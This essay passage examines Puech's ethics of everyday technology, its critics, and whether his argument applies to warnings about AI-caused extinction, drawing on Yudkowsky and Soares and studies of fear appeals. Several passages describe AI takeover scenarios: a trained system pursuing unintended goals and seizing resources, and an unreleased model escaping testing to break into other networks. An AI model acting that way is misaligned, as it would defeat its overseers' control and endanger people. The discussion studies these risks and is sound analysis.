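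Puech answered that he had used masculine pronouns because feminine ones would have looked strongly ideological to French readers in 2008. He also cited research on innovation by users and rates of computer and Internet ownership. He conceded that Africa lagged but noted that mobile and shared access there seemed to be growing fast. The ownership figures address the suspicion that his technological human being is a rich Westerner, but not the point about power, because billions of people can own a phone whose software a few companies control. Jonathan Zittrain, a legal scholar Puech cited, had warned that sealed devices were replacing the open computers on which users had been free to invent.

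The most probing criticism came from a sympathetic reader, Tsjalling Swierstra, a Dutch philosopher with a past in non-violent resistance who shares many of Puech's sources. Swierstra (2015), in *Does an Old Art Suffice for New Problems?*, says that Puech's remedy does not fit his diagnosis. Puech describes a modern self that has accepted too much technology and lost its way amid abundance, but he recommends non-confrontation, which seems suited to people who fight technology. Swierstra also suspects that the complaint about abundance belongs mainly to the middle and upper classes.

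Puech published a reply in the same journal, but the Facebook example already contains a possible answer to the mismatch. A user who quietly leaves stops accepting too much without starting a fight, so one practice would address both problems. The example doesn't settle another of Swierstra's doubts. He asks why opposing something for positive reasons should be less confrontational than opposing it to avoid harm, and whether anyone can separate the two in practice. Puech's reasons for avoiding Facebook are nearly all harms, and even a positive reason, such as wanting one's evenings back, amounts to saying that the site wastes them.

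Swierstra also defends disruption, because people learn from it. Puech's view is closer to this than it seems. In 2018 he presented the moral disruption of the technosphere as a challenge that calls for wisdom, and people can learn from such a challenge. He wanted to meet it with a new philosophical "software" drawn partly from virtue ethics and the ethics of care.

Puech and Swierstra still disagree sharply about politics. Puech had adopted the slogan that one should bypass the system instead of confronting it, and Swierstra takes this to mean that individual strategies would replace political and ethical ones. He worries that Buddhism taught people to adapt to a world mostly beyond their control, whereas technology has made the world easier to change and people therefore more responsible for it. "We won't solve climate change by growing our own vegetables", he writes, and he suspects that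 such activities attract people because they are immediately gratifying.

On climate Swierstra is right, since a gardener still buys electricity from whatever power stations the country has built. His alternative also keeps most of what is valuable in Puech, who would have to give up only the idea that ethics can replace politics. Swierstra would like people's everyday tinkering with devices to inform the ethical assessment of technology, and both to inform political decisions about the conditions for good technology. Micro-actions would still matter, partly as evidence of what people need and can do.

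Erik Paredis's comment, which appeared beside Swierstra's, is titled "Which Wisdom Can Change the World?" According to his profile on the Belgian research portal, Paredis works on sustainability transitions in a department of political sciences. Scholars in that field study how whole systems for energy, food or transport are replaced by others, looking at infrastructure, regulation and business as well as habits. From that standpoint, a wise user would need to know which of her habits a system depends on and which it can easily do without. Puech admits people lack this knowledge. In the 2020 chapter he writes that "we do not exactly know" how to improve our small everyday behaviours, and he counts the skills for judging them among those that still have to be taught.

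## What the argument implies for warnings about AI and human extinction

Puech appears to have published nothing on whether AI could cause human extinction, so any answer based on his work is an inference. His ethics deals with phones, fridges, cars and websites, which people choose to use and can stop using, but it also offers two general tests. In *Ordinary Technoethics*, he defines "sustainable" as the capacity to be accountable for one's actions, both personal and collective, and he rules out the wish to preserve present welfare and power. He also takes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt the advice to ask what is really important, rather than urgent or fashionable, and what one can do about it in practice. Anyone would agree that human extinction is important, but it is much harder to say what one person can do about it.

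### The warning

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement signed by leading AI scientists and company heads. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) quotes it: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The paper also cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5 per cent, if AI reached human level. The signatories of the 2023 statement gave no argument and asked nothing of ordinary people. Puech's argument best fits this kind of warning, where a reader can agree with every word and have nothing to do afterwards.

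In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute base their argument on how developers make AI systems. Developers don't write an AI's goals into it. A training process adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what its goals are. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy, but people later invented sweeteners that contain almost none. A trained system could likewise end up pursuing something its makers never intended. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if such a system were far more capable than people, it would take the resources it needed, nobody could stop it, and humanity would not get a second attempt.

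Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement to stop anyone from building such a system. Governments would enforce it by monitoring large concentrations of computer chips. They ask ordinary readers to contact their elected representatives and join lawful protests.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a catastrophe narrative, because the disaster is its main reason to act. It isn't technophobic, since it concerns one kind of machine and not ordinary technology such as fridges. It also departs from Ellul's belief that nobody can steer technique, because its warning would be pointless if governments couldn't stop the work. Its title is a conditional, the form of warning that Dupuy thought too weak to persuade anyone.

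### Do such warnings make people passive?

Puech's argument implies that people who hear about a vast system heading for disaster conclude that their own choices don't matter. No published experiment seems to have tested this for AI. Researchers have mostly tested a related claim, that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography.

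Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim in 2024 in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each treatment group read five headlines with their opening text, about either AI as an existential threat, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines like those in the *New York Times*.

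The existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. The best evidence that they distracted from those harms came from the second experiment, where they reduced the harms' rated impact by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance after correction for multiple tests (adjusted *p* = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the estimate was an increase of 0.11 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants in that experiment thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

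This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people worry less about other things. We can't infer much about agency from it, because somebody can worry about both biased software and extinction and feel helpless about both. Some of the experiments included outcomes closer to Puech's concern, such as whether participants would sign a petition for responsible AI development and how powerful they thought AI was, but the article doesn't report those results.

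Distraction might still happen in institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether talk of extinction caused the growth in hype and investment. They grew at the same time, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. The paper concedes that some distraction is possible when speakers discuss only future systems and explicitly play down present harms. None of this would help Puech's argument much, since he complains about what individuals stop doing and never expected a great deal from institutions.

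Research on fear in general bears more directly on passivity. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles containing 248 independent samples and 27,372 people. In each study, researchers compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who saw a frightening message about a risk with those of a comparison group. The average effect was positive, at *d* = 0.29, a little under a third of a standard deviation. The average person who saw the frightening message therefore moved further in the recommended direction than about 61 per cent of the comparison group.

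The meta-analysis also tested messages with an efficacy statement, which assures people that they can do what the message recommends or that doing it will work. The combined data did not support one theory's prediction that fear without this assurance would backfire, but they did support a milder prediction, that fear works better with the assurance. In an antismoking study by Wong and Cappella, for example, the frightening message had no effect on intentions in the low-efficacy condition (*d* = −0.01) and a large one in the high-efficacy condition (*d* = 0.81). But individual studies vary a good deal. In a study of exercise, Wurtele and Maddux found a very large effect with no efficacy message and none when they told women only that they were capable of exercising, though each comparison involved just forty women.

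On average, frightening people does not paralyse them, even when nobody tells them what to do. This is evidence against the general claim that catastrophe narratives cause passivity. But most of these studies concerned risks that the people addressed could do something about, such as smoking, cancer or road accidents. Nobody can honestly tell a reader that she can prevent the building of a superintelligent machine, so a truthful efficacy statement about AI has to be much weaker, perhaps that her letter will add to many others.

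Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear worked better for actions that people need to take only once, such as getting vaccinated, than for those they must repeat. Puech's micro-actions are nearly all repeated, like the daily choice between the stairs and the escalator, so he may be right to avoid fear when he wants to change habits. But writing to a representative or signing a petition is more like getting vaccinated, so Yudkowsky and Soares have better reason to use fear.

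The closest study of whether AI warnings prompt people to act is less encouraging. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans to find which would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. In each of fifteen rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest and those about children also did very well, while those about existential risk scored lowest overall. Existential risk did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six themes.

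The method ranks messages against one another, so one theme has to come last even if all six move people. The survey had no control group that saw no message, and it did not measure whether respondents felt able to influence anything. The result therefore shows that extinction is a poor choice of theme for a campaign, but it does not show that hearing about extinction makes people give up. Trippenbach and colleagues, who take the extinction risk seriously and want the public to act on it, explain the low score partly by terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against reminders of death. That explanation is doubtful, because Tannenbaum's collection included 89 studies that used the word "death", and none of the predictions from terror management theory that the team tested held up.

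Two other findings in the same paper matter more for Puech's argument. An earlier survey of about 10,000 people in five countries found that respondents saw AI and technological change as something that happens to them, which Trippenbach and colleagues call disempowering. Yet internet searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low. People seem to have learned this powerlessness from something other than extinction warnings, perhaps from employers and social media companies that change the terms without asking them.

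The other finding is that people in focus groups cared a great deal about losing their jobs to AI but rarely connected it with politics, because they often thought retraining was their own responsibility. That belief is close to the self-reliance Puech recommends, and here it kept people from acting together on the AI risk that moved them most.

Trippenbach and colleagues credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with affecting both public opinion and policy. They think it worked because viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. Nobody has a comparable memory of an AI takeover, so a film about one might have less effect. Still, the example counts against the idea that a catastrophe narrative must leave its audience passive.

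### Can users' choices reach the danger?

Puech claims that small choices keep large systems going. This is partly true of an AI company, since subscriptions bring in money and managers learn from users' habits what to build next. Someone worried about chatbots and children can keep a companion app off a child's phone, which removes much of the danger to that child. Extinction is different because the danger need not depend on anyone using a product.

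While a company is testing an unreleased AI system on its own computers, the system might escape the test and break into other firms' networks. Customers could not have prevented this by using a chatbot more thoughtfully, because none of them would have asked the system for anything.

Puech could rightly reply that customers' money helps to pay for such systems, and a large enough boycott would slow a company down. But one laboratory is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose five laboratories each have an independent 10 per cent chance of building a system that escapes control. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. If a boycott closes one of them, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. That drop of seven percentage points would be well worth having, but it requires a boycott that ruins a major company, and it assumes that the customers don't move to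 the other four.

Puech's advice about Facebook fails here for the same reason. Staying off Facebook at least gave a person more free time, but never using a chatbot does nothing to reduce a person's exposure to an uncontrollable AI.

Puech's approach works better for a slower kind of danger. Hoes and Gilardi cite the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who distinguishes accumulative AI risks from decisive ones, in which an overwhelming event such as a takeover ends or cripples humanity. Accumulative risks are smaller harms that together wear down institutions and people's ability to cope, until an ordinary shock causes a collapse. This resembles the slow catastrophes of Puech's 2009 title, and users do contribute to it when they stop checking what they read or hand over judgements they used to make. His advice not to delegate what is essential would have some effect, but competition would limit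 it, since a firm that keeps people in charge of a task may lose business to a cheaper firm that doesn't.

Puech's distrust of experts is also fair in some cases. For instance, the heads of the leading laboratories might agree among themselves how capable to let their systems become. They would then be deciding how much risk everyone should run, probably in technical terms that most people can't follow.

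In *Ordinary Technoethics*, Puech warned against plans that an elite designs in the abstract and imposes on everyone else. An agreement of this kind would fit that description, and it would leave the decision largely to people who profit from it. But his alternative, an ethics that grows out of ordinary use, could not set such a limit, because users cannot see what an unreleased model can do. If the experts shouldn't decide alone, the rest of the public has to take part through legislatures, courts and regulators.

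Trippenbach and colleagues explain why ordinary people still count at that point. When voters don't rank an issue highly, elites and institutions mostly determine the policy, but campaigns that raised an issue's importance have often put it on the political agenda. A phone call to a representative is as small an act as anything on Puech's list and takes less effort than giving up a car. Puech would have difficulty recommending it, because the caller asks somebody else to act and may start a fight. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend this kind of act, so on AI they offer ordinary people more to do than Puech does.

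### Alombert's different objection

Anne Alombert, a French philosopher and former member of France's national digital council, also thinks the extinction debate is badly framed, but for different reasons than Puech. In a 2025 essay for La Vie des idées, which cites the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, she argues that people are facing a new industrial revolution that automates intellectual work, as earlier ones automated manual work, rather than a conscious algorithm or a digital mind.

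She refers to two French philosophers who resisted such comparisons earlier. Gilbert Simondon complained in 1958 that people treat machines either as mere matter or as robots with hostile intentions, and Georges Canguilhem later attacked the habit of describing the brain as a computer. *Aux miroirs de l’Intelligence Artificielle* (Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine, 2026) continues the theme in a three-way conversation about AI's psychological and social effects on people, beyond its risks and opportunities. Alombert questions the view of human beings implied by the phrase "artificial intelligence".

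Applied to AI, Puech's argument would be that the extinction story leaves its audience with nothing to do. Alombert says that the story misdescribes AI, so research on fear appeals can't count against her. She could accept that the warnings move people to act and still think those people are acting on a mistaken idea of AI.

The objection misses part of the warning. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the machine is very capable and pursues something its makers did not intend, but they don't need it to be conscious. A system with no inner life could still break out of a test, just as an automated industrial process can get out of control.

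Alombert's points about automation hold whether or not the extinction argument is sound, and Puech's view that people learn ethical judgement partly by writing emails is a good illustration of what is at stake. Someone who has a chatbot write to a grieving friend gets less of that practice, and he can regain it by writing the letter himself. But if Alombert is right that this is an industrial revolution, such private choices will protect only some of what people stand to lose. The working day became shorter in the nineteenth century because factory workers organised and legislators passed factory acts, not because workers chose their tools more wisely.
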